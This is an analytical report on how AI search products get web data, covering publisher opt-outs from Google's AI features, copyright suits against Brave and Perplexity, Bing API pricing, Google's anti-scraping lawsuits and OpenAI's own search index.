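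Google's AI answers reduce the traffic that persuaded publishers to admit Googlebot. The Pew Research Center found that users clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when an AI Overview appeared and 15% when none did, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, a report from Taiwan. Only 1% clicked a source cited in the overview. Google may show overviews more often for questions that a few sentences can answer, which could explain part of the difference. But even half of Google's traffic is worth more to most sites than anything a new search engine can offer.

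Google has offered publishers some controls for years. The Google-Extended label in robots.txt restricts the use of their pages for Gemini, but does not cover the AI features in Google Search. The "nosnippet" tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but also removes the preview under the page's ordinary link. Cloudflare's customers told Cloudflare that neither gave them effective control.

In September 2025, the US court in the antitrust case refused to order Google to give publishers a separate opt-out. In the UK, however, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed rules in January 2026 and, on June 3, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. Publishers can also refuse to let Google use their content for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and Google must link clearly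 to sources in its AI answers. Google has until early March 2027 to comply and must publish a compliance report every six months.

Google replied that it was testing the opt-out with a limited number of British sites (CBINEWS, *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*, 2026). It also plans to extend the controls worldwide (Stan, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, 2026). It has another reason to do so because the European Union opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 into the same two AI features and the lack of a way to opt out of them.

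Cloudflare wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler with its own firewall, without relying on Google to honour a setting. The CMA described this as an "equally effective intervention" but rejected it after Google said it would be too onerous. Palmieri and Hufnagel reply that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers. Separate crawlers would be easier for outsiders to check, and they would also make Cloudflare's product more useful.

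An individual publisher may gain little by opting out. Google can still write the overview from other sites' pages, so the publisher loses its citation while its ordinary link still appears below an AI answer. Opting out threatens Google only if many publishers do it together, or if one has information nobody else can supply. The CMA hopes the opt-out will strengthen publishers' position in licence negotiations with Google. That would make Google's AI answers more expensive to produce but wouldn't add any pages to a rival's index.

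### Brave against News Corp

A newcomer might avoid refusals by crawling websites without a distinctive name. Brave, a browser company with its own search index, does this, and it is now in court with several of the largest American newspaper publishers.

The dispute began in February 2025, when News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, demanded that Brave stop using its articles and pay for past use. Brave Software (2025) sued News Corp 13 days later, asking a federal court in California to declare Brave's conduct lawful. The two sides dropped that case in June to negotiate. The talks failed, and Brave sued again on May 19, 2026. News Corp countersued on July 21.

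News Corp does not object to ordinary search engines. Its *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) describes a lawful search engine as one that lets site owners block its crawler and shows extracts of around 50 words beside a link. News Corp accuses Brave of hiding its crawler so that publishers can't reliably detect or block it, and of selling much longer extracts to AI companies through a search API, the paid interface that software uses to query a search engine. It names Perplexity, Cohere and Mistral as Brave's customers.

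Brave told the court that it never indexes paywalled pages or pages with a noindex tag, and that its results come only from sites that Google also indexes. In effect, Brave relies on the permission that sites have given to Google. That is reasonable given that sites often allow Google's crawler and block others, but it prevents site owners from allowing one search engine and refusing the other.

The case turns mainly on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors:

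| Factor | Brave's argument | News Corp's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Brave turns articles into a search engine, which News Corp doesn't offer | Brave resells the text and adds nothing to it |
| Nature of the work | News articles are largely factual | Journalists make creative choices about what to include and how to tell it |
| Amount | Each extract has at most 300 characters, on average under 1% of the source | Brave stores full copies and sells extracts of up to about 250 words |
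| Effect on the market | Links send readers to the publishers | AI companies that buy from Brave have less reason to buy a licence |

Brave's and News Corp's accounts of how much text Brave supplies are partly compatible. Brave may give a chatbot up to five extracts from one website, which at 300 characters each would total 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. News Corp's examples of 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from Barron's and 120 from The Wall Street Journal are all below that total. However, News Corp also alleges that single extracts ran to between 150 and 260 words, with up to five per result, and that Brave once reproduced a whole New York Post article with minimal changes.

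The length of extracts matters a great deal to an AI search product. In Hua and Xiao's test, the model typically used about 240 words from each page. Brave's extracts are therefore about as long as a chatbot needs, and nearly five times as long as the ones News Corp accepts. A ruling that limited extracts to 50 words would barely affect Brave's search engine for people, but would make its results much less useful for grounding a chatbot's answers.

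To show market harm, News Corp points to its licences with OpenAI and Meta, and to similar deals by Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times. It argues that AI companies already pay for this use, so copying without a licence costs publishers money. The argument is somewhat circular, because a publisher is entitled to that income only if the use requires a licence, which is what the court must decide. But the deals show that AI companies will pay for news when they have to, which makes it harder for Brave to argue that publishers lose nothing.

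Brave also told the court that if indexing required payment, new search engines would become prohibitively expensive and only Google and Microsoft would remain. News Corp replies that it has never refused to license its content, even to Brave. Both can be right, since a licence that OpenAI can easily afford may be far too expensive for a company of Brave's size.

News Corp is asking for up to $150,000 for each infringement. At that maximum, a thousand infringements would cost $150 million, more than the roughly $100 million in yearly revenue that press reports attribute to Brave. News Corp also wants the court to order the destruction of any index that Brave can't show to be completely free of the newspapers' work. Brave would find that hard to show, because other websites quote and republish news articles, and a search for duplicate pages can easily miss a few copied paragraphs.

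Brave appears to have removed News Corp's sites from its results since March 2025, according to News Corp. Brave's users and the AI companies that depend on it have therefore lost some coverage before any judge has ruled on fair use.

### The New York Times against Brave and Perplexity

The New York Times sued Brave on November 2, 2026, and the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel filed a nearly identical suit the same day. *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the Times's own test, Brave's API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one article. That is about five times the limit Brave had described to the California court in 2025. Brave may have changed its product since then, and one article can't show how often this happens. But if the test is accurate, Brave can hardly defend that result as a short extract.

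The newspapers accuse Brave of copying articles into its index and delivering them through its API, AI answers and browser. They also accuse it of helping its customers and users to infringe copyright, and of profiting when they do. They say a browser setting that gets round paywalls breaks a US law against bypassing technical protection. Brave had not answered in court when the suits became public, but its defence against News Corp suggests that it will again argue fair use.

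The New York Times had already sued Perplexity, on December 5, 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity first copies articles into its search index and feeds them to language models, then produces answers that repeat or closely summarise them. The Times also claims trademark infringement, because Perplexity allegedly showed invented statements beside the newspaper's name.

Perplexity asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss parts of the Times's suit and a similar one by the Chicago Tribune, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. It argued that the newspapers had not alleged "volition", which roughly means that the company itself, rather than a user, chose to make the copies. The argument seems to fit Perplexity's answers, which users ask for, better than its index, since Perplexity decides what its crawler stores.

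Other publishers have brought similar claims. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items, according to Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026). Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Perplexity in September 2025, and two News Corp companies did so in October 2024.

In an early ruling in August 2025, the court refused to dismiss the News Corp companies' case against Perplexity or move it to California. This means only that the claims were strong enough to proceed, and most of the reasoning that the Times quotes concerns Perplexity's connections with New York. The ruling doesn't settle whether a company may copy articles into an index for chatbots.

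The outcome for newcomers depends on which kind of copying a court rejects. If judges object only to long extracts, a search engine can shorten them and keep its index. If they decide that the copies inside the index also need a licence whenever the customers are AI companies, every independent supplier would have to negotiate with publishers or delete the publishers' pages from its index.

### What licences would add to the cost

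A licence gives an AI company legal certainty and often a direct supply of articles, so it doesn't have to get past a firewall. News Corp signed a $250 million deal with OpenAI in 2024 and a $50 million-a-year deal with Meta in 2026, according to *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026).

A newcomer could not sign many deals at Meta's price. By the earlier estimates, an index of 30 billion pages costs about $88 million a year, including licences for things like flight data but not for news. Ten deals at $50 million a year each would add $500 million a year. To cover them at half a cent per query, the company would have to sell an extra 274 million searches a day. For an AI company that spends $8.8 billion a year on computing, the same deals would add less than 6% to that spending.

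Smaller companies would probably pay less, because publishers can base the price on the number of users. These companies could also leave some publishers out. A 2025 study by Kai-Cheng Yang of Northeastern University, which the Times cites in its complaint, found that Perplexity's APIs cited the Times in 1.7% of their answers. A general search product could therefore manage without one newspaper, particularly when others report the same events, but losing most of them would ruin its answers about the news.

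Negotiated licences also can't cover the long tail, because no company can negotiate with millions of site owners one at a time. Automatic payment could reach them, but small prices add up quickly. The 30-billion-page index needs 720 billion downloads a year. Suppose 1% of those cost a tenth of a cent each:

720 billion × 1% × $0.001 = $7.2 million

That is affordable, but the same charge on every page would total $720 million, 60 times the $12 million cost of crawling.

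Publishers could instead charge each time a chatbot uses a page, so the newcomer wouldn't pay for pages that nobody asks about. But if an answer uses five pages at a tenth of a cent each, publishers would receive half a cent, as much as the supplier charges for the search. The supplier would have to charge more or pay publishers less. Google would not have this cost as long as sites let Googlebot in for free.

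An AI company can leave crawling and licensing to a supplier, but this may not remove the legal risk. *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the newspapers name Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that buy content from Brave. The newspapers call such customers "knowing receivers" of stolen content, although Brave is the only defendant in the two November suits.

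## Search results rented or scraped from Google and Microsoft

A company that doesn't want to crawl, license and rank the web itself can use another company's results. It can negotiate a syndication contract with a search engine, pay per query for a search API, use a grounding service inside the supplier's cloud, or buy results that a scraping company has copied from Google. These options differ in what the customer receives, what it may do with the results, and how suddenly access can end.

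### What each kind of supplier provides

Under a syndication contract, a search engine licenses its results, and sometimes its adverts, to another company. Yahoo replaced its own index this way in 2009, and Neeva bought Bing's results while it built an index. The supplier and customer negotiate the price and whether the customer may store or reorder the results. They seldom publish these terms, so there is no list price per thousand queries. The customer is fairly safe until the contract runs out, but a start-up with little traffic may struggle to get a contract.

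A search API is usually open to anyone who pays the posted price. The customer's software sends a query and gets back a list of pages, usually with titles, addresses and extracts. Valyu (2026), which sells such an API, points out that the software can then filter the list, reorder it or pass it to any language model. The supplier's terms may not allow everything the software can do. Microsoft's *Legal Terms for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* let a model use the results only temporarily, to answer one query from one user, and barred the customer from training a model on them. Independent suppliers such as Brave, Exa and Valyu set their own prices, so the half a cent per query assumed earlier ($5 per 1,000) is only a rough guide.

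With a grounding service, the customer never handles the search results directly. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* lists a price of $14 per 1,000 transactions, with a limit of a million a day. The service works only inside certain Microsoft products, mainly its Azure cloud. When a model running there requests a web search, the service searches Bing and returns a summary of the results. The customer must show its users the sources and a link to the Bing search.

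Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) prohibits customers from storing, caching or reselling the output, training a model on it, or using the service to create a competing database. These terms cover access outside enterprise products such as Azure Foundry, which have separate terms. Customers also may not modify the output without permission, which seems to rule out reordering it. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but Microsoft can also revoke a customer's rights immediately in writing. Microsoft promises to defend customers against claims that the service itself infringes copyright, which matters more now that publishers are suing suppliers of search results.

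Scraping gives the customer Google's own ranking, which Google does not sell to most AI companies. The best-known supplier is SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, with about 42 employees and a few million dollars in yearly revenue. It runs automated searches on Google and sells the results through an API. The customer has no contract with Google, so it hasn't agreed not to store or reorder the results, but Google can try to block the scraper at any time. The price depends partly on how difficult and expensive Google makes scraping.

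A large company may use several of these sources at once. In September 2025, Meta had a deal with Google, used Bing's API, appeared on SerpApi's customer list and was reportedly building its own index, according to Kahn (2025), in *Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason to cheer*.

### How Microsoft raised its prices and closed the Bing API

For years, Bing's API was the easiest way for a small company to get results from a very large index. In February 2023, the month it added a chatbot to Bing, Microsoft told developers that API prices would rise on May 1. On one common plan, the price of 1,000 web searches went from $7 to $25, according to ITPro's *Microsoft hikes Bing Search API prices to “reflect technology investments”* (2023). Microsoft said the new prices reflected its investment in Bing.

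Microsoft charged companies more if they fed the results to a language model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Search APIs Price Going Up 10x* (2023) gives prices of $28 and $200 per 1,000 transactions for this use. These were probably the ends of a range rather than the prices before and after the increase, because Microsoft's *Pricing for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* still lists $28 for customers making up to a million transactions a day. Even $28 was four times what ordinary web searches had cost before the increase.

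On May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would shut down the Bing Search APIs on August 11, giving customers about 90 days to find a replacement. It recommended Grounding with Bing, which cost $35 per 1,000 queries. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*, that was 40% to 483% more than the old service, depending on the customer's plan.

Developers complained that the replacement gave them no access to the raw results, according to Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* (2025). A company that had built its own ranking on top of Bing's results therefore couldn't keep its product unchanged by paying more. It had to move part of the product into Microsoft's cloud or find another index. Cui and colleagues think Microsoft closed the APIs to steer developers towards its platform for building agents. As investors, they have reason to stress the opportunity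 for start-ups, but Microsoft's choice of replacement fits their interpretation.

Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) cites reports that closing the APIs would not affect large customers such as DuckDuckGo.

Microsoft has since cut the price of Grounding with Bing by 60%. The table shows what a product with a million searches a day would have paid over a year at each price, if every search counted as one transaction:

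| Service | Price per 1,000 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bing API before May 2023 | $7 | $2.6 million |
| Bing API from May 2023 | $25 | $9.1 million |
| Grounding with Bing, mid-2025 | $35 | $12.8 million |
| Grounding with Bing, September 2026 | $14 | $5.1 million |

The comparison is approximate because, as Valyu notes, a grounding transaction and a search are different units. Still, the cost of using Bing's index rose fivefold in about two years and then fell by more than half, and a start-up could not have planned for either change.

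In June 2026 Microsoft launched Web IQ, a search service for AI agents that uses Bing's index and returns passages instead of whole documents. Microsoft reports that 95% of searches finish within about 165 milliseconds, nearly two and a half times as fast as the next best service in its own tests.

Unlike Grounding with Bing, Web IQ gives developers the titles, addresses, extracts and dates directly, for use with any language model. That restores much of what they lost when the API closed, but Microsoft limits access to selected enterprise customers, who have to apply, and its page for them lists no price. A small competitor can no longer just sign up, as it could before August 2025.

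### Google's refusal of OpenAI

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI had had "significant quality issues" with a search supplier he did not name, which Fortune took to be Bing. In July 2024, OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results. According to an email shown at the trial, "having multiple partners, and in particular Google's API," would let OpenAI provide a better product.

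Google declined in August, saying that the arrangement would involve too many competitors, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025). Google had already made a similar deal with Meta, so it evidently could supply an AI company but did not want to supply OpenAI.

Google's refusal to sell OpenAI better search results made commercial sense. Selling them would have brought in fees but helped ChatGPT, which draws people away from Google. ChatGPT competes with Google's Gemini app and increasingly with Google Search, which now writes its own answers. Conger's *Google is building an AI fence around the internet it once championed* describes a study in which users never left Google's AI Mode in about 75% of sessions, though Google disputes the study's methods.

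OpenAI had money, users and a willingness to pay, so its failure to get a licence is strong evidence that the market would not have solved the problem for smaller companies. (The court later ordered Google to offer syndication to certified competitors.)

### Evidence of Google's results in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT in autumn 2024, one of its executives described Bing as an "important" part of a set of services. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Search Is Powered By Bing's Index & More* (2024) reported a test by Ivan Hristov, a website owner. He deliberately got one of his sites penalised by Bing, and it disappeared from ChatGPT's search results as well, while Google still listed it.

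A test in July 2025 gave a different result. Abhishek Iyer invented a nonsense word, put it on a page that no other page linked to, and submitted the page only to Google. Soon after Google indexed the page, ChatGPT could define the word.

Schwartz (2025) describes how Aleyda Solis, who advises companies on search rankings, published a new page and checked that neither Bing nor ChatGPT could find it. Once Google had indexed the page, ChatGPT answered a question about it with the same words as the snippet in Google's results. A day later Bing had indexed the page too, but ChatGPT still repeated Google's snippet and said it could not access the page itself.

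These results are hard to explain unless text from Google was reaching ChatGPT. Iyer's page had no links for another crawler to follow, and an independent crawler would probably not have produced Google's exact snippet. But each test used a single page, so the tests can't show how often ChatGPT relied on Google. A chatbot would also be most likely to need a second supplier for unusual new pages.

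The tests don't identify the supplier either. Kahn reports that SerpApi once listed OpenAI and Apple as customers. By September 2025 their logos had disappeared from its website, which still listed Perplexity and Meta. A listed company bought something from SerpApi, but not necessarily for its chatbot. Marketers buy the same data to track how their websites rank, and SerpApi's customers also include Uber and Adobe (Stan, 2026, *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*). For OpenAI, though, the customer list and the tests support each other. In September 2026 Peec, which sells tools for tracking brands in chatbots, found that ChatGPT still used scraped Google results alongside OpenAI's own index and other suppliers.

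Scraping apparently let OpenAI get some of Google's results despite Google's refusal, but OpenAI could not rely on this access.

### Google's measures against scraping

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop automated searches. It gives visitors it doesn't recognise a test that a person's browser passes without the person noticing. Google says that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found a way round it.

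In September 2025, Google also removed a setting that let software request 100 results at once, so getting 100 results now took ten requests instead of one. Semrush, which sells search data to marketers, confirmed that the cost of a complete analysis had risen tenfold. DataForSEO, another data company, found a method that cut the cost by 80%, but Google blocked it within five days. Later that month, Google limited one of SerpApi's faster products to three ordinary results per search. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives the full sequence.

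These measures make scraping more expensive without court action. They affect an agent that searches deeply more than a chatbot that needs only the top few results. Hsu and colleagues got much better answers by letting an agent search through up to 1,000 results. At ten results per request, getting 1,000 results from Google would take 100 requests for a single query, if Google showed that many results at all.

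### Google's lawsuit against SerpApi

On December 19, 2025, Google sued SerpApi in a federal court in California under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The law bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work, and providing a service for doing so. Google asked for between $200 and $2,500 for each violation. At the minimum, a million searches would cost SerpApi $200 million, dozens of times its yearly revenue.

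SerpApi replied that Congress wrote the law to protect encrypted DVDs and software from piracy, not to let a platform close off pages that anyone can see. It pointed out that Google had named its system SearchGuard, not "CopyrightGuard". It also argued that Google had no right to sue over other people's copyrights, that SerpApi had never bypassed SearchGuard in the legal sense, and that the law's ban on services covered only those who sell the technology for bypassing protections.

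Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on July 20, 2026, but rejected several of these arguments. She found that anyone injured by a violation may sue, that Google had plausibly described how SerpApi got around SearchGuard, and that a defendant doesn't have to sell the technology to break the law.

Google lost because of what its results pages contain. It had described them as collections of public information, often with a Knowledge Panel, a box of facts that may include a licensed picture. The judge reasoned that SearchGuard can't be protecting a copyrighted work when a results page has no copyrighted content, and she permanently dismissed that part of the case.

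For pages with a licensed picture, Google had to show that SearchGuard worked with the authority of the picture's owner. Google had licences to display such pictures but had told the court nothing about their terms. The judge let Google try again on this narrower point.

Google filed a new complaint in August that added licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). Google dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps, and what remained depended on three contracts that SerpApi had not seen (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). The judge dismissed this version too, on November 9 according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

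She gave Google until November 30 to file a third version with the missing details about licences and ownership. If Google missed the deadline, the dismissal would become permanent. Her decisions concern only whether Google had described a valid claim under this law. Schwartz (2026) emphasises in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that scraping is lawful.

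Google can't easily claim to own its search results, partly because they consist mostly of text that its crawler copied from other websites. A company whose pages contain its own users' writing may have a better case.

In October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, two other companies and Perplexity in New York, alleging that they bypassed Google's SearchGuard to copy Reddit's content from search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court treated SearchGuard as a measure that controls access to content and let Reddit proceed with its claim that SerpApi provides a service for bypassing it. The court dismissed a related claim because SearchGuard does not control what people do with the content once they have it.

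The two courts reached different conclusions at an early stage, although they were considering different content. The New York case may matter more to AI companies because Perplexity is a defendant, so the court could decide whether a customer is liable for results that someone else scraped. If it is, a chatbot's owner could no longer avoid liability by buying results from a scraper.

### What dependence costs a rival

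Grounding with Bing costs $14 per 1,000 transactions, or 1.4 cents each. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT sent an average of 3.1 queries when it searched. A company whose chatbot did the same with Grounding with Bing would pay about 4.3 cents per request, if each query counted as a transaction. A user who made ten such requests a day would cost the company about $13 a month. That is most of a $20 subscription, before the cost of running the model, whereas an extra query costs Google almost nothing.

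High prices also make building an index more attractive. By the earlier estimates, a company that buys searches at half a cent each needs 47 million a day before its own index of 30 billion pages becomes cheaper. At 1.4 cents, it needs only about 17 million. For an index of 400 billion pages, which costs $881 million a year plus 0.167 cents per query, the break-even point falls from about 720 million searches a day to 196 million, because the company saves 1.233 cents on each query instead of 0.333. A supplier that charges too much will therefore lose its largest customers first. Smaller customers can't build their own index, but they can switch between suppliers or combine them, and some of the customers that Cui and colleagues interviewed already do so for better coverage.

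Combining suppliers helps less when none of them has indexed the obscure page a user needs. Microsoft concedes in its announcement of Web IQ that "grounding systems cannot exceed the quality of the world they observe." A chatbot that relies on Bing has the same gaps as Bing's index, which are probably largest for rare queries, and a better language model can't fill them. The customer is also bound by the supplier's decisions about which sites to exclude, as Hristov's penalised site shows.

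A customer that isn't allowed to store search results can't use them to start its own index. Its searches may also help the supplier, since Microsoft's terms allow it to collect each query, the results it returned and the user's network address. A rival that rents results from Bing may therefore be passing on the rare queries it would need to become independent.

The greatest risk is that Microsoft and Google both run AI products that compete with those of their customers. Microsoft gave developers 90 days to stop using an API that some had built whole products on. A company that scrapes Google results might get no notice, because Google can change its defences against scraping overnight and has no reason to warn the company.

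## Indexes that Google's rivals have built

A company that wants to stop depending on Google and Microsoft has to build its own index. Microsoft built its index long ago, Brave and Perplexity sell access to theirs, and OpenAI is building one while still buying results from others. The sizes given below for rivals' indexes are the companies' own figures.

### Microsoft's Bing

Microsoft has spent about two decades and nearly $100 billion on search, but Bing still has far fewer users than Google. Michael Schechter, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Bing's growth, testified in 2025 that Bing struggles with recent events, local information and long-tail queries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025).

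Crawling alone can't keep local information complete and current. A restaurant that closes for a private party may tell Google, because most of its customers look there, but not Microsoft. If the restaurant's website doesn't mention the closure, even crawling it every hour won't reveal it. Google also gets information from its users, who contributed half of the new places on Google Maps in 2019.

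Bing's gaps also affect Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Schechter gave the example of someone asking Copilot for a good pizza restaurant nearby. Copilot may write a poor search query because it has seen few local queries on Bing, and it can use only the data Bing has. A better language model could improve the query but couldn't supply the missing data. Schechter called wrong answers to such questions "extinction events" for Copilot's user base, because people who get them tend not to come back.

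More queries seem to have helped Bing. Its results became more precise after it began supplying Yahoo's search results, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). This is only modest evidence, because the government was arguing that Google's rivals needed more users, and Microsoft may have improved Bing in other ways at the same time. Yahoo still buys its results from Bing and handles a little under 10 billion queries a year.

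### OpenAI's 80% target

ChatGPT began using other companies' search results in 2023. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified in April 2025 that there was "a huge quality difference" between OpenAI's search supplier and Google, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025).

OpenAI aimed to serve about 80% of its search traffic from its own index. Kahn quotes Turley as calling this "a lofty goal, and we're nowhere near close". Turley thought 100% was possible in the long term, but too distant and uncertain to plan for.

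The target is harder than it sounds. In the usual account of the 80–20 problem, the first 80% of queries are the easy ones. But Turley also testified that a bit more than half of what people want to do in ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries, according to a trial exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice. Suppose half of ChatGPT's searches are common and half are rare. An index that answered every common search would reach only 50%, and would have to answer 60% of the rare ones as well to get to 80%. (This is a rough calculation, because Turley was describing what people use ChatGPT for, not counting searches.)

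Rudzki (2026), in *ChatGPT built its own search index*, writes that OpenAI started work on the index in 2023 and aimed to reach 80% by the end of that year, but also traces the project back to early 2024. The 2023 deadline is probably a mistake, because it would have given OpenAI less than a year to build most of a search engine, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes the 80% goal without a deadline.

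Accounts also differ on how long full independence might take. The judge asked Turley how long OpenAI would need, with Google's data, to offer an AI tool that could compete with Google Search. Law360 reported from the courtroom that Turley suggested five years, with caveats, and added, "I've consistently underestimated how hard this problem is." In the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of what appears to be the same exchange, OpenAI would need at least five years just to find out whether it could answer every query from its own index.

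Neither version is a forecast that OpenAI will be independent by 2030. Both assume full access to Google's data, but the court later ordered Google to share only part of it. Turley had an interest in stressing the difficulty, but Bing still has trouble with rare queries after two decades, which suggests he wasn't exaggerating much.

Turley said even an index without the long tail would be a "multi-year project", partly because some publishers don't let OpenAI crawl their sites. He hoped ChatGPT would grow quickly enough to send publishers more readers, which would give them a reason to allow crawling.

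### Signs of the index inside ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence since the trial comes from Peec AI, a company whose customers pay to track their brands in chatbots, and which therefore has an interest in finding something new for them to track. Its researchers examined the data that ChatGPT's servers send to a user's browser while the chatbot writes an answer.

Between May 21 and July 21, 2026, this data included a label for the source of search results: Labrador, Bright, Oxylabs or SERP (short for "search engine results page"). Rudzki, who works at Peec, identifies the last three as outside scraping services and Labrador as OpenAI's own index.

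Labrador is a group of indexes for the general web, PDFs, YouTube, news, research papers, Wikipedia, local information, finance, law, medicine, shopping and images. The news index has separate parts for the last day, the last week and everything older. This lets OpenAI crawl less, because it can constantly refresh the small part with today's news and leave the rest alone. Labrador also stores each page's full text and its crawl and publication dates, so ChatGPT can use a page without opening it again.

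OpenAI's own indexing seems to be furthest along in shopping. In mid-August 2026, Rudzki found an experiment called "prefer-index-over-serp-v3" in 8% of chats. The name suggests that OpenAI was comparing its own product index with scraped results, and "v3" suggests that it had tried at least twice before. At least five shopping experiments were still running on September 2, two of them on OpenAI's own index. Shopping is a reasonable place to start because a product index can focus on shops and leave out most of the web's obscure pages.

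The settings of another shopping experiment give some idea of how the search works. The search starts with a pool of 400 products, uses BM25 to choose ten sources, and also uses embeddings and a re-ranker that handles 400 candidates. These methods are standard in other search engines. Rudzki takes the label "ann4096" to mean a nearest-neighbour search over embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, but it could also mean 4,096 candidates, since "rerank400" refers to 400 candidates.

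Two further tests suggest that OpenAI stores many pages. In the first, Peec's researchers asked ChatGPT for the latest home pages of several publications about search, using its lockdown mode, which can't open live pages, and it returned saved copies. This shows that OpenAI keeps some pages, but the sites were well known, and OpenAI may have saved their pages because earlier users had asked for them, whereas an index also has to include pages that nobody has asked for yet.

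In the second test, Metehan Yesilyurt of Peec published a website with a billion pages to see how many OpenAI would crawl. By early September 2026, OpenAI had crawled 6 million, at a rate of 35,000 requests an hour. At that rate, crawling the whole site would take more than three years. Rudzki argues that OpenAI wouldn't crawl so heavily unless it was storing the pages for search. That is plausible, but OpenAI also crawls the web for training data. Fetching 6 million pages from a test site also takes time that the crawler could use on pages people need.

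Rudzki also cites job advertisements. One is for engineers to design "indexing systems, retrieval pipelines, and serving layers", which fits a search index well. Another is weak evidence of a huge web index. It mentions exabyte-scale databases, and an exabyte would hold 10 trillion pages at 100 kilobytes each. But the team runs databases for all of OpenAI's products, and these databases presumably also hold users' conversations and files.

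Together, the labels, experiments and job advertisements are strong evidence that OpenAI has a working index. They don't show how many pages it holds, how good its results are, or what share of ChatGPT's searches it answers. A count of the labels would cover only the questions Peec's researchers asked, and the labels disappeared after two months, so they can't show whether the share is rising.

### OpenAI's outside suppliers

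Rudzki counts at least eight outside sources that ChatGPT still uses:

- Bright, probably the company Bright Data, which scrapes Google's web results and Google Maps
- Oxylabs, which scrapes Google for news
- a third scraping channel, labelled only "serp"
- Yelp and TripAdvisor, for local businesses
- Microsoft's Web IQ
- two unidentified channels, "b1" and "b3", one of which leads to Google Maps

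The number of suppliers could be smaller, because one company may run more than one of these channels. There is good evidence that ChatGPT depends on other companies' search indexes. Microsoft says Web IQ serves ChatGPT. Malte Landwehr, another Peec employee, asked ChatGPT on certain days about a website that had no visitors from search. Google's statistics for the site showed a jump in activity on those days, so something was searching Google on ChatGPT's behalf.

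OpenAI's own index may also depend on its suppliers. Rudzki thinks OpenAI combines its own crawling with ranking signals from Google, Microsoft and others. If so, even when an answer comes from Labrador, OpenAI could have found the page, or learned that it was a good one, through a scraped Google result. If Google managed to block every scraper, OpenAI would keep the pages it had already stored but would find new obscure pages more slowly.

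### Perplexity

Perplexity started with a thin layer of software on top of other companies' services and later built its own index, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Taking on Google search*. The company opened the index to developers in September 2025 through a search API, which it said drew on hundreds of billions of web pages.

Perplexity's search system splits each page into smaller parts and ranks them separately, according to AI News' *Perplexity launches Search API for developers with internet-scale access*. Its infrastructure includes search software made by another company, Vespa, as described in Vespa's *Perplexity at a Glance*.

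AI CERTs gives more detailed figures for Perplexity: over 200 billion addresses, tens of thousands of indexing operations a second, and a price of $5 per 1,000 requests. At 20,000 pages a second, Perplexity would take about 116 days to process all 200 billion once. It presumably revisits news sites much more often and many other pages less often.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's measurements, in which PerplexityBot reached less than a hundredth as many pages as Googlebot. Perplexity may hold many addresses whose pages it has never copied, which would make its index smaller in practice than 200 billion addresses suggests. Or it may get pages without using PerplexityBot, which would make its index less independent.

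Perplexity has also depended on others to rank its results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, testified in April 2025 that it used ranking signals from outside companies that collect results from search engines, including Google. A company can therefore own a large store of pages and still rely on Google to rank them. Perplexity may have become less dependent since the API came out, which was after Shevelenko testified, but SerpApi, which collects search results, still listed it as a customer in September 2025.

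It is unclear whether Perplexity has enough users to pay for such an index. AI CERTs reports about 200 million queries a day, while Vespa reports more than 780 million a month, or about 26 million a day. The higher figure may include developers' requests, or several searches for each question. An index of 30 billion pages was estimated earlier to break even at about 47 million searches a day, which is between the two figures. An index of 200 billion pages would need many more.

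### Brave and its browser users

Brave launched its search engine in June 2021. The technology came from Cliqz, a European search engine that closed in 2020. Its team continued under the name Tailcat, and Brave bought Tailcat in 2021, according to *The day the search API market lost half its players*.

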